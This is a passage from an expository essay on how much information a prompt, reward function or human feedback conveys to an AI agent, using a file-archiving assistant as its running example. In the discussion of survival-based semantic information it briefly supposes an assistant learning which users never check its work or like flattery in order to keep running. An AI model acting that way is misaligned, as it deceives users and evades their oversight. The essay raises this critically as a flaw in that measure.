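H(X|W) is redundancy, the variety of ways to describe the same world. H(W|X) is ambiguity, which Shannon called equivocation. If the file user has only two sentences available, one for reports and one for invoices, there is no redundancy and the equation reads 1 = 4 + 0 − 3. The three missing bits are ambiguity. The identity holds for any two random variables, so it doesn't depend on the logic, but it does separate two reasons a prompt's length can mislead, since a long prompt may contain repetition and a short one may leave several possibilities open.

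A more ambitious theorem in the same report gives a semantic version of channel capacity, which can be higher than Shannon's. This result is shakier because the report only sketches a proof, and the expression it labels as the probability of error tends to 1, not 0, at rates below the supposed capacity. The theorem also defines error leniently, as a case in which the sent message is true and the received one is false. If "Archive the old reports" arrived as "Do something with the files", this would not count as an error, because the vaguer message is still correct, even though the assistant would not learn what to do with the files. Bao and colleagues limit their model to factual statements and exclude Weaver's level C, the effect on conduct.

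Saz and Fekri (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Logical Decision Making*, take conduct into account. In their traffic setting, each car sees only its immediate surroundings, and a roadside server can send it a few more observations, each a sentence of formal logic. The cars follow rules such as "stop if there is a pedestrian in the intersection". For each rule, Saz and Fekri group all the states of the world that would trigger it into a "goal state". Differences between states in the same group don't matter for that rule.

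The server then picks the observations that leave the least uncertainty about which goal states hold. This uncertainty is based on cont. For a goal state with probability c, it is proportional to c(1 − c), which is greatest when c is one half and zero when c is 0 or 1. The server does not need to report a parked car two streets away, even if it is surprising, when no rule depends on it.

In a simulated city with 20 cars and 8 pedestrians, the researchers compared each car's action with the one it would have taken if it had seen everything nearby. In the most favourable setup, the actions matched 86.9% of the time with no message, 98.4% with one chosen observation and 100% with three. With five randomly chosen observations, they matched only 95.2% of the time. The gains were smaller when the server had to rely on what other cars had seen, because often no car had seen the relevant pedestrian.

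These results show that choosing by relevance to the rules works, but they are weaker evidence for cont itself. The exact probabilities involve exponents with billions of digits, so an ordinary computer would round the probabilities to zero. The program therefore uses a substitute for cont, which ranks sets of observations first by how many goal states they fail to confirm directly. Counting the confirmed goal states might have worked nearly as well, but the experiment compared the program's method only with random choice.

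The method also starts from rules that the cars already have. Once the user has asked the file assistant to archive superseded reports, the method could show the assistant that it should look up each file's version history and can ignore the author. But an instruction has to convey the rule itself.

### Where the numbers come from

All these measures depend on the choice of language. In the file example, "archive" and "erase" carry one bit each. Suppose the company has three archives, and the language has a separate word for each. There are now four treatments, and if they are equally likely, "erase" carries 2 bits and "archive" only 0.42, even though the user's wishes and the files haven't changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there would be infinitely many possible worlds for English as a whole, a problem Carnap and Bar-Hillel avoided by keeping their language small.

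Choosing a language doesn't determine the probabilities of its statements. Carnap and Bar-Hillel calculate the information in the statement that two particular people in their census are both men. It is 2 bits if all 64 state descriptions are equally likely. It falls to 1.74 bits under a probability function that lets people learn from experience, so that finding one man makes the next person more likely to be a man. An assistant that expects users to treat similar files alike should likewise count "archive the May report and the June report" as carrying less information than the total for the two instructions counted separately, but logic alone doesn't determine how much less. Saz and Fekri describe both the structure of the language and its probabilities as modelling choices in their own system.

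Estimating the probabilities from what users have wanted in the past would make the numbers less arbitrary, but they still wouldn't reflect what is at stake. For example, "Don't erase the superseded reports along with their drafts" and "Don't archive the superseded reports along with their drafts" each rule out exactly one of the sixteen requests, and both have a cont of 1/16 and an inf of 0.09 bits. If those drafts are the only copies, ignoring the first prohibition would lose them permanently, while ignoring the second would leave some unwanted files in the archive. A measure that distinguishes the two needs a score for each outcome as well as a probability, which is how decision theorists calculate the value of information.

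## Measuring information by the difference it makes

The value of information is how much better the best decision becomes, on average, once the decision maker has a message. If x is what the user wants, a is what the assistant does and u(a, x) is a score for the result, the value of a message m is

V = E[maxₐ E(u | m)] − maxₐ E(u)

The first term is the average score when the assistant picks the best action after each message it might receive. The last term is the average score of the best action it could take without the message. The American engineer Ronald Howard and the Soviet physicist Ruslan Stratonovich both developed the idea in the 1960s. Stratonovich's *Theory of Information and its Value* (2020), first published in Russian in 1975, combines Shannon's theory with the theory of optimal decisions.

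### Three answers of one bit each

"Clear out the old reports" left three questions open, each worth one bit. Suppose the harms from wrong guesses add up, and a wrong guess does 1 unit of harm if it is about drafts, 5 if it is about what makes a file old, and 100 if it is about whether to erase or archive. Without answers, the assistant gets each question wrong half the time, so an answer prevents an average of 0.5 units of harm for drafts, 2.5 for age, and 50 for erasing. A user with time to add only one clause can prevent 50 of the 53 units of expected harm by saying whether to erase or archive.

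The economist Jacob Marschak made the same point in *Economics of Inquiring, Communicating, Deciding* (1968). He compared learning the style and colour of a bride's dress, which takes two bits, with learning whether a stock will rise or fall, which takes one. Someone who could double or lose a fortune on the stock would rather know about the stock. Marschak concluded that the number of bits in a message is unrelated to its value.

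This goes slightly too far, because a limit on bits is also a limit on value. Stratonovich studied a function V(I), the most that a message of I bits could be worth. In the file example, a message with two possible wordings can be worth up to 50, one with four 52.5, and one with eight 53. In *Value of Information in the Mean-Square Case*, Belavkin, Pardalos and Principe (2024) work out a case where the receiver has to estimate a number. If the user has in mind an age at which reports become old, and the assistant's uncertainty about it follows a bell curve, each extra bit can at best halve the assistant's typical error. The theory grew out of Shannon's rate-distortion theory and, like it, gives a limit. A badly chosen message may fall far short of that limit, as when an investor receives two bits about a dress, which are worth nothing to them.

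Some researchers still measure information in bits but count only the relevant ones. *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information* (Weinberger, 2024) uses KL divergence to measure how far a message shifts the probabilities of whatever informs a decision. Information about the dress then scores zero for the investor. But if the user's request is what informs the decision, the three answers about the files still score one bit each, because the formula doesn't include the consequences of the decision.

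### Safe defaults

The two possible mistakes about erasing can lead to different losses. Suppose that erasing reports the user wanted archived still loses 100, but archiving reports the user wanted erased loses only 2, since someone can erase them later. An assistant that always archives is wrong half the time but loses only 1 on average. The value of the answer therefore falls from 50 to 1, although the answer still carries one bit. The question about age, at 2.5, is now the most valuable to settle. Its value may fall too, if most of the loss from getting age wrong came from permanently erasing the wrong reports.

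If the user wants the reports erased with probability p, always archiving loses 2p on average and always erasing loses 100(1 − p), so archiving remains the better default unless p is above about 98%. At that threshold, the user's answer is worth nearly 2, the most it can be worth with these losses, but it carries only 0.14 bits because the assistant is already almost sure. At even odds, the answer carries a full bit but is worth half as much.

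A safe default gives the assistant no information about what the user wants, so communication still fails at Weaver's semantic level. Instead, somebody, usually a designer, has worked out beforehand which mistake people can undo. That judgment is also information, and it can be wrong. If privacy law obliges the company to erase the reports, archiving them may be the worse mistake, and an assistant that archives whenever it is in doubt will make it every month.

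### Blackwell's theorem

Bits don't track the value of information, and a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s shows why no other single number can track it for every goal.

Blackwell's theorem compares two channels that carry information about the same thing, here the user's request. One channel is a garbling of another if someone could imitate it by adding noise to the other's output or deleting parts of it, without looking at the request again. For example, a message that settles only drafts is a garbling of one that settles both drafts and age. According to the theorem, as stated in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017), one channel is at least as good as another for every set of goals and every prior if and only if the second is a garbling of the first.

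Half of this is easy to prove. A receiver with the better channel can garble the channel's output and then act as a receiver with the worse channel would, so it can't do worse. The half that matters here, which is harder to prove, is that if neither channel is a garbling of the other, each is better for some goal.

Suppose one message settles only whether to erase, and another settles both drafts and age. Neither is a garbling of the other. For a user with the original costs, the first message is worth 50 and the second is worth 3. For a user whose company backs everything up each night, so that a mistake about erasing costs 2 either way, the first is worth 1 and the second is still worth 3. Any single score must be higher for one message or equal for both, so it will be wrong for at least one of these users.

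Mutual information is one such score. A garbling never has more of it than the original, by the data processing inequality, but a message can have more of it and still be less useful. Marschak's lecture has a good example, about whether to fly to an appointment when there is a 10% chance of deadly weather:

- One barometer is right 80% of the time, in good weather and bad.
- The other always shows high pressure before good weather, but gives warning of only half the dangerous days.

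The second barometer carries 0.19 bits of information about the weather, and the first carries only 0.10. If missing the appointment is c times as bad as dying, a traveller who flies only on high pressure loses 0.02 + 0.26c on average with the first barometer and 0.05 + 0.05c with the second. The first is better when c is below one seventh, which Marschak said was "surely my case". But by the same figures, someone who puts c below about 1/37 should stay at home whatever either barometer shows, so both are worth nothing to that person.

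Rauh and colleagues give an example in which the extra bits are about a distinction that doesn't affect the decision. Adapted to sorting files, the example has three eighths duplicates, which the assistant may keep or archive, three eighths files to keep, and a quarter files to archive. One set of labels carries 0.66 bits per file and another carries 0.31. With the first set, the files that matter and that the assistant handles correctly make up at most 3/8 of all files, compared with 1/2 for the second, because the first set mainly helps it pick out duplicates. Requiring a channel to carry more bits under every prior would not solve the problem. Earlier work, they note, had found channels that pass this test and still do worse in some decision problem.

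A designer can rank more messages by considering fewer goals. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes the Lehmann order, which covers only problems where states and actions both run from low to high and higher actions suit higher states. Choosing how many years to keep reports could be such a problem, but choosing between erasing and archiving by file type probably isn't. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) instead uses a looser definition of garbling, which makes more pairs of messages comparable. In either case, to call one prompt better than another, the designer has to know something about what users will want.

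Comparing a prompt with the same prompt plus one clause needs no such knowledge. The shorter prompt is a garbling of the longer one, because anyone could produce it by deleting the clause. The longer prompt should therefore be at least as good for every goal. But the theorem assumes that the receiver makes the best possible use of what it gets, and a real model may be distracted by a clause it should have ignored. Even an ideal reasoner can be worse off with a message if the probabilities themselves are unclear, depending on the reasoner's attitude to ambiguity (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025).

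### Scrambling what a system knows

The user's costs have so far come from outside the assistant. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, objected to this kind of approach. If an observer assigns the goal, they argued, the information has meaning for the observer rather than for the system. They proposed instead to call information semantic when a system needs it to go on existing. Their method has four steps:

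1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a time span.
2. Choose a viability function, a measure of how far the system still exists at the end of that span. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly use the negative of the entropy of the system's state. Only a minute share of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so if its state could be almost anything, it is probably dead.
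3. Scramble the correlations between the system and its environment at the start, leave the laws that govern them alone, and let events run. The resulting loss of viability is the value of the information.
4. Repeat this with partial scrambling, which merges some states of the environment so that the system can't tell them apart. Find the version that keeps viability intact with the fewest bits of mutual information. Those bits are the semantic information.

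For example, if birds that have hidden food for the winter are moved to random forests, more of them will die, because what they remember no longer matches where the food is. By contrast, swapping rocks between fields does not make them more likely to crumble.

In the paper's numerical example, food lies in one of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is, and can eat it from one place away. Its knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But food in any of the three central places is within its reach from the start, so it doesn't need to distinguish them. Merging those three removes 0.95 bits that are accurate but don't affect viability. Any further scrambling of the remaining 1.37 bits would reduce viability.

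The same procedure works with the user's goal in place of survival, after one change. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's viability function depends only on the system's own state, but the success of a file job depends on the folder and on what the user wanted, so the score must depend on both. Suppose an assistant knows all four answers, and we then shuffle the answers about drafts among users. If a folder has no drafts, the shuffling does no harm, so only three of the four bits are semantic. If it has drafts, all four are semantic, including the one worth only half a point. The number of semantic bits therefore doesn't show how much is at stake, which only the loss at step 3 measures.

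That loss is also different from the value of information. With the safe default, an answer about erasing was worth 1. If the assistant instead receives another user's answer and trusts it, a quarter of the time it will erase reports that it should have archived, a loss of 100, and a quarter of the time it will archive reports that it should have erased, a loss of 2. The average loss is 25.5. The value of 1 assumes that the assistant knows it has no answer and falls back on archiving. The 25.5 applies when the assistant doesn't notice the mix-up, so it is the relevant figure for a company worried about instructions reaching the wrong assistant.

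Using survival as the measure again gives strange results. The user's wishes about the drafts contain no semantic information unless they affect whether the assistant keeps running, while a notice about tonight's power cut may contain a lot. The result is stranger still if the user asks the assistant to finish the job and then delete itself. An assistant that understands the request and complies uses information in a way that ends its existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat information that lowers viability as the formal counterpart of a mistake, or misrepresentation, so this assistant would count as mistaken even though it understood the request perfectly.

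Measuring survival over a longer time helps a little. Over a year, a company may well replace an assistant that erases the wrong files, so knowing what users want would help the assistant survive. But knowing which users never check its work, or which ones like flattery, would also help it survive. A measure based on survival can't distinguish this knowledge from an understanding of the job.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert anticipated part of this problem, acknowledging that the scientist chooses the viability function in their framework too. They reply that viability, unlike an ordinary goal, applies to any physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, and that an agent nearly always has to exist to achieve anything else. The second point is sound for bacteria but weaker for software that can finish a task, shut down and leave its user satisfied. Their objection to outside goals has little force here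 because they were trying to define what information means to a system. Judging whether a person has conveyed their intent to the system requires a goal that comes from that person.

Later researchers have mostly applied the framework to living things and simple models of them. According to *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023), the only earlier use was with synthetic cells. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes the foraging work, in which researchers measured viability by a forager's expected lifetime and added noise to its senses. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) reports that the noise had no measurable effect on survival up to a point, beyond which survival declined. It adds that practical use requires simpler definitions of viability and simpler ways to scramble. This simplification is needed because even sixteen requests can be merged into groups in more than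 ten billion ways.

At least one engineering application extends semantic information beyond survival. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) defines it as what a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence", and measures viability by the probability that the system ends up in a specified set of states. A drug delivery system's designers choose its goal, so this comes close to replacing survival with the user's goal.

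### Informing, instructing and motivating

All these methods assume that a message changes what the receiver knows. Messages can also show a receiver how to do something, or make it care more about the result. In *Towards a Behavioral Theory of Communication* (1958), the operations researcher Russell Ackoff separated these three effects and measured each by comparing the receiver before and after the message.

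The comparison uses what Ackoff called a purposeful state, in which someone wants something and has several ways to pursue it that are not equally good. *A definitial note on cooperation, conflict, and competition* (Ackoff, 1962) describes such a state with three sets of numbers: the probability P that the person will choose each action, the probability E that a given action will lead to each outcome, and the value V of each outcome. The expected value of the state is the sum of P × E × V over all actions and outcomes. A message informs by changing the choice probabilities, instructs by changing how effective the actions are, and motivates by changing the values. "Instruct" here means only teaching someone how to do something, so it doesn't cover every request.

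A user informs the assistant by telling it to archive the reports, instructs it by adding that it should split large files first or the archive will reject them, and motivates it by mentioning that the auditors need the reports in March. Suppose the desired outcome, with a value of 1, is that the reports have left the folder but are still recoverable. If the assistant is equally likely to archive or erase, and archiving works 80% of the time, the expected value is 0.4. Making the assistant certain to archive raises this to 0.8. The tip about large files, if it makes archiving reliable, adds only 0.1 when the assistant is still equally likely to erase the reports, but 0.2 once it is certain to archive them.

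Ackoff's scheme has an advantage for commands, which are neither true nor false. The information in "Archive them" lies in its effect on what the assistant chooses, so the command doesn't need to describe anything. For the same reason, the amount of information doesn't show whether the assistant understood the message. A sentence that makes the assistant certain to erase carries as much information as one that makes it certain to archive, and only their expected value distinguishes them.

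The expected value is unreliable for messages that motivate, however, because they change the values used to calculate it. Someone could persuade the assistant that only a tidy folder matters and that nobody needs to recover anything. Erasing everything would then rate highly under the assistant's new values. Ackoff's definition also allows a state's value to be calculated for another individual, who in an assistant's case should be the user. If the user's values are held fixed, telling the assistant about the auditors is worth something only if it makes the assistant more likely to archive the reports or more careful when archiving them.

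## How many bits it takes to steer an agent

Stratonovich's function V(I) gives the most that a message of I bits could be worth. Shannon's rate-distortion function answers the reverse question, which is how few bits a message needs if the result only has to be good enough:

R(D) = min I(X;A), subject to E[d(X,A)] ≤ D

Here X is what the user wants and A is what the assistant does. The distortion d measures how far A is from X, and D is the highest average distortion the user will accept. The minimum is over every rule that gives the probability of each action for each wish, so it covers every possible wording of the message. If one fixed action keeps the average distortion within D, the rate is zero and the user needn't send anything.

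The formula works with any distortion measure, but the number of bits depends heavily on the choice. For the three questions that "Clear out the old reports" left open, with even odds on each, the table shows how many bits would cut the average distortion to a tenth of what guessing would give.

| Distortion | Average from guessing | Bits to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if anything in the request is wrong | 0.875 | 2.33 |
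| The number of wrong answers | 1.5 | 2.14 |
| Harm: 1 for drafts, 5 for age, 100 for erasing | 53 | 0.84 |

In the last row, nearly all of the 0.84 bits concern whether to erase or archive, and the assistant may still get that wrong about one time in forty. A sender can approach these averages only by encoding many jobs together. A user with a single job would have to specify whether to erase or archive, which takes one bit.

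In engineering, designing with the last kind of distortion in mind is called goal-oriented communication. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which a message is judged by whether the task succeeds, rather than by how accurately the receiver can reconstruct the sender's information. In one case study, filtering out redundant commands to a drone cut the data sent by more than 60% without making control less effective.

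### Regret as the distortion

The harm in the table is a form of regret, which is how much worse the result is than the best one available, by the user's own standard. Regret is also the natural measure of distortion when the message is a reward function. If a developer writes or learns a reward function that differs from the true one, the distortion is how much the user could lose when a system acts on it.

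Comparing two reward functions number by number doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying every reward by a thousand makes a huge numerical difference but changes no preference between policies. Conversely, two functions whose values are all close to zero can be almost identical numerically and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

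For a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of three changes:

- **Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping** gives each situation a number Φ, such as how many files the assistant has sorted so far, and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward at each step. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run the additions cancel, leaving only −Φ(start), which the assistant can't affect.
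- **S′-redistribution** moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. If archiving works 80% of the time, paying 10 for a success and nothing for a failure is equivalent to paying 8 for every attempt.

Because of these equivalences, even perfect information about how someone ranks policies can only narrow their reward function down to a group of functions that produce the same ranking. Researchers call this partial identifiability. According to Skalse and colleagues, a 2022 paper derived the exact conditions under which two reward functions are interchangeable for computing a given policy or other quantity. A sender therefore doesn't need to use any bits to distinguish between functions in the same group.

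However, the saving lasts only as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose that keeping a file is worth 9. If the archive works 80% of the time, archiving is worth 8 under both reward functions, so an assistant with either one keeps the file. If someone then repairs the archive so that it always works, archiving becomes worth 10 under the first reward function and stays at 8 under the second. The first assistant now archives the file and the second still keeps it, and we can't tell from the user's earlier message which of them is right.

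Distances between reward functions build on the same idea. EPIC, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced, removes the effects of shaping and scaling and then measures how well the remaining rewards correlate. As the EPIC distance between two functions goes to zero, so does the regret from following the best policy for one when the other is correct. STARC distances also remove redistribution, which requires some information about how the environment behaves. They guarantee that whenever the second reward function ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

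J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂)

J₁ is a policy's average total reward under the first function, so the left side is the regret from switching to π₂. The theorem shows that a constant U exists, but not that it is small enough to reassure a particular user. A second theorem bounds the worst-case regret from below, so a small distance is necessary for low regret as well as sufficient.

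One version of the scale runs from 0, where two reward functions rank policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in the opposite order. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, which means they are more or less unrelated.

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and a comparable STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856. In a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate distances from samples. The estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the true distance was zero. The estimate for the exact opposite reward was 1.71. Such estimates may be good enough to rank several learned reward functions, but not to establish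 that any one of them is safe. Someone also has to write down the true reward function before measuring a distance, so these distances are better suited to tests with known goals than to short requests from users.

### Distortion in prompts and language models

Research on language models has also used rate-distortion theory, with other measures of distortion. Developers often shorten long prompts because they pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (Nagle, Girish and colleagues, 2024) defines the rate as the average share of tokens kept, and the distortion as the mismatch between the model's output and a reference answer. Classical theory lets engineers design both the encoder and the decoder, but here the model is a fixed decoder, so they can design only the compressor. This makes finding the best trade-off between rate and distortion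 a linear program.

They solved it exactly for strings of four to ten binary digits, with seven questions such as how many 1s a string contains or whether it is a palindrome. The compressor can do much better if it is given the question. If the question is whether the number of 1s is odd or even, the compressor can replace any string that has an odd number of them with the single digit "1", and a model that answers correctly will give the same answer. Most existing methods were far from the limit. Only the researchers' own method, which is given the question and keeps more of the prompt when the question is hard, did better than the best possible compressor that isn't given the question.

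When a question has one right answer, matching the reference answer is close to giving the user what they want, but most instructions have no reference answer. In *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration*, a randomised trial of 358 runs, Johnson and Lee (2026) compressed instructions that AI agents had written for other agents. Keeping about half of the tokens cut the total cost by 27.9%, but keeping about a fifth raised it by 1.8%, because some replies grew longer and output tokens cost more than input tokens. They judged quality by how similar the replies were to one another. If the full prompt led an agent to erase the wrong reports, a compressed prompt that caused the same mistake would score well.

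*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) proposes a broader theory in which the token replaces the bit as the basic unit. Its rate is directed information, a version of mutual information that counts only the influence of earlier symbols on later ones. For a model's initial training, the distortion is the KL divergence between what people wrote next and what the model predicts. For later training, the theory replaces the distortion limit with a minimum average score from a reward model trained on human preferences.

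Neither of these is about the intent of the person typing. Suppose nine in ten people who write "Clear out the old reports" want the reports archived, the rest want them erased, and the training text reflects this. A model with zero distortion would then archive nine times in ten and erase otherwise, regardless of what the user wanted. It would do the wrong thing 18% of the time, compared with 10% for a model that always archived. A reward model might correct this fault by penalising erasure, but it would be applying the raters' preference, and this user may be among the one in ten who want the reports erased.

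### Sending actions instead of descriptions

Work on remote control comes closer to conveying intent because it measures distortion by what the receiver does. *Remote Contextual Bandits* (Pase, Gündüz and Zorzi, 2022) studies a decision maker who sees the situation of each of many agents and tells a distant controller what those agents should do. For example, a website's owner might see who is visiting while a separate company places the advertisements. A contextual bandit is a repeated choice whose reward depends on the action and the situation, or context. The decision maker has to learn the best actions from the rewards.

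The simulations use sixteen equally likely contexts and sixteen actions, so describing a context takes 4 bits. If each context has a different best action, sending the learned policy's choice also takes 4 bits per agent. When contexts share a best action, the decision maker can send fewer bits by leaving out everything about the context that doesn't affect the choice. It takes 3 bits per agent if the contexts form eight groups, each with its own best action, and 1 bit if they form two.

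With very many agents, the entropy of the best action is a sharp threshold for the communication rate. Above that rate, the average regret per round can fall to zero, but below it some agents must keep taking worse actions however long the learning continues. The required rate is low at first because the decision maker doesn't yet know which contexts need different actions, and a policy that ignores the context takes no bits to send.

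The sixteen kinds of file work the same way. Suppose all kinds are equally common, and the user wants eight archived and the other eight kept. If the assistant can't see the files, telling it what to do with the next one takes one bit, while telling it the file's kind would take four. If the assistant can see the files, the user could instead send the whole rule once, using up to sixteen bits, one for each kind. After sixteen files, sending the rule takes fewer bits than sending a separate instruction for each file.

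When the channel can't carry the exact policy, the choice of distortion matters again. *Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits* (2022), a longer paper by the same researchers, sorts the contexts into groups and sends only the group number, with KL divergence as the distortion. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so the paper tests both orders on the same task, with two groups and one bit per agent in both cases. One order led to lower regret than sending the exact policy, while the other never settled on the best actions. The order that failed produces a more spread-out policy because it penalises leaving out anything the intended policy might do. These results come from only five runs.

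### Choosing from what the agent would do anyway

A receiver usually has some tendencies of its own, and a sender who knows them can send less. Kobus and Gündüz (2026), in *Remote Action Generation*, consider a controller that sees the rewards and an actor that doesn't, although both see the current situation. Let P be the probabilities that the controller's policy gives to each action, and let Q be the probabilities that the actor would use without guidance. Sending a specific action drawn from P, with a code designed for Q, takes about

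H(P) + KL(P‖Q) bits

But often the controller doesn't need any particular action, as long as the actor's choices follow P. That takes only about KL(P‖Q) bits, with the following procedure:

1. Both sides use shared random numbers to draw the same list of candidate actions from Q.
2. The controller gives each candidate a weight of P/Q, which is high for actions that P makes more likely than Q does.
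3. It picks a candidate at random in proportion to the weights and sends only its position in the list.
4. The actor looks up that position and carries out the action.

The list needs a length of roughly 2 to the power KL(P‖Q), which is why the position takes about KL(P‖Q) bits.

Suppose that the file assistant would archive with probability 0.9 and erase with probability 0.1. If the user wants the reports archived, conveying that takes log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. If the user wants them erased, it takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. "Archive" is usually the first candidate on the list, while "erase" first appears in tenth place on average. Erasing takes more bits because the assistant is less likely to do it, not because it is dangerous. If the assistant usually erased, "archive" would take more bits. If Q gives erasing zero probability, the divergence is infinite and no list will contain "erase".

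In these two cases the user wants one definite action, so the entropy H(P) is zero and the user can't save any bits compared with sending the action. The user can save bits when indifferent between several actions. For example, if any of eight archive folders will do, and the assistant would pick one of them at random anyway, naming a folder takes 3 bits but letting the assistant choose takes none.

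Kobus and Gündüz also give an upper bound of KL + log₂(KL + 1) + 4 bits for a single use. For "erase" the bound is 9.4 bits, but one bit is enough to choose between two options directly, so the procedure is useless for one such choice. If the user wants a hundred files archived and the choices are encoded together, the bound is about 23 bits, compared with 100 bits at one bit per file.

The GRASP system also trains the actor to imitate the actions it receives. This matters because a fixed Q would save almost no bits. If Q is uniform over all actions, the number of bits per action rises towards log₂ of the number of actions as the controller's policy becomes definite, which is as many as it would take to send the action itself. With imitation, the number of bits starts near zero because the controller and actor begin with identical policies, rises while the controller is learning faster than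 the actor can follow, and falls once the controller's policy settles.

Across fifteen combinations of environment and learning algorithm, including simple control tasks, an Atari game and groups of up to twenty actors, GRASP used on average one twelfth of the communication needed to send actions and one forty-first of that needed to send rewards as 32-bit numbers. Performance was generally similar. The reduction relative to sending actions ranged from about 1.6-fold in one test of balancing a pole with two possible actions to more than 200-fold for a simulated running robot. It was largest where the alternative was to send 32 bits for every dimension of a continuous action, which is easy to improve on. Kobus and Gündüz calculated how much communication GRASP needed from the probability of each chosen position, rather than measuring transmitted messages.

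For a language model, the KL divergence produced by steering a whole reply is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal computations to raise a reward. Ideally, the method would maximise the reward minus a multiple of this sum, measured against the unaltered model. The sum is hard to optimise directly, so the method penalises a more tractable approximation. The KL divergence is the same quantity as when a message steers the agent, but here it measures how far the intervention moves the model from its usual behaviour.

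### What the sender has to know

The figure of 0.15 bits holds only if the sender knows Q. In GRASP, the controller keeps an exact copy of the actor's policy and sees the same situation, and Kobus and Gündüz acknowledge that the method doesn't work without that shared view. A person instructing an assistant has no such copy. If they don't know whether the assistant archives by default, they can't tell whether they need to type "archive", and if they guess wrong, they may leave out a word that mattered. Even a correct guess is hard to turn into a shorter message in English. By Scarlett's estimate of 1.34 bits per character, "Archive them" takes about 16 bits and "Erase them" about 13, although the first request needs only 0.15 bits and the second 3.3.

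The sender also has to have P already. GRASP's controllers found theirs by trial and error over half a million to 20 million steps, with a reward after each one. A user clearing out a folder can't run that many trials to find out what they want, and can supply information only at human speed. If they have never thought about the drafts, they have no P for them, so KL(P‖Q) can't tell us how many bits it would take to convey what they want.

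## How much human feedback can carry

A person can also steer an assistant by comparing two of its results, scoring one, or writing down what went wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect thousands of these judgments to train language models. Each judgment comes from someone with limited time and attention, and several recent papers work out how much information it can convey.

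### Two stages in one person

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the person giving feedback as two channels in a row. What the person wants, U, becomes an internal judgment, H, which becomes a visible signal, Y, such as a click or a sentence. By the data processing inequality, Y can't carry more information about U than the narrower stage lets through. A reviewer who notices four faults but has only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button conveys at most one bit. If the reviewer notices only one of the faults, unlimited space for comments won't help them report the other three. Cao expects the first stage to be the narrower one in most cases, citing research on how people simplify problems, but doesn't measure the capacity of either stage.

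Fano's inequality turns this limit into a minimum error rate. Suppose a system has to use the signal Y to identify the intent J, which is one of M equally likely intents, and is wrong with probability P.

1. Before the signal, the uncertainty about J is log₂ M bits. Afterwards, it is log₂ M − I(J;Y).
2. Finding out whether the system's guess was wrong resolves at most one bit of this, because the answer is yes or no.
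3. If the guess was right, no uncertainty remains. If it was wrong, at most log₂ M bits remain. This happens with probability P, so on average at most P log₂ M bits remain.
4. Therefore log₂ M − I(J;Y) ≤ 1 + P log₂ M, which rearranges to

P ≥ 1 − (I(J;Y) + 1) / log₂ M

For sixteen intents and one bit received, the bound is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, the figure given earlier for "Clear out the old reports". It is lower than the true minimum error rate of seven in eight because it has to hold for every signal that carries one bit. For example, a signal could name the correct intent 49% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other fifteen. It would also carry one bit, but an assistant that trusted it would be wrong only 51% of the time.

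Cao's theorem replaces I(J;Y) with the capacity of the human channel and multiplies the bound by the smallest loss that a wrong choice can cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes the bound weak when some mistakes matter much more than others. With the earlier harms of 1 for drafts, 5 for age and 100 for erasing, the smallest mistake causes 1/106 of the largest possible harm, so the bound for the eight remaining requests is below 0.01. Listing only two requests, one to erase and one to archive, would make every mistake serious, but log₂ M would then be 1 and the bound would never be above zero. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the choice between erasing and archiving, which matters most to this user.

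The theorem also gives the capacity needed for a target error rate. If every mistake counts fully, an error rate of 10% requires at least 2.6 bits for sixteen intents and 16.9 bits for a million.

Cao also proves an upper bound on the error using PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a trained system can do on new cases than on its training data. That limit depends on how far training moved the system from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, relative to the number of labels. A system that fitted many labels by changing only a little probably didn't just memorise them. Cao shows that the average movement is at most the number of labels times the channel's capacity, plus terms for other things the system may learn from the data, so the same capacity appears in both bounds.

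This upper bound is very loose. The number of labels cancels out, so collecting more labels doesn't shrink the allowance. At one bit per label, the allowance is at least 0.59 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible result. At three bits it exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The upper and lower bounds apply to the same error only if the training data come from the artificial mix of intents used in the lower bound and the training loss matches the true loss.

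### Whether more labels help

The number of labels doesn't appear in the lower bound, and Cao concludes that more labels alone can't get a system past it. But the theorem gives the system one signal per target, so each new label comes with a new target, as when many users each type one request and all want different things. The theorem doesn't cover a thousand labels about one fixed target, such as a company's policy on old reports, where the information can add up. Three more one-bit answers would give the file assistant everything it lacks, although each has no more capacity than the first.

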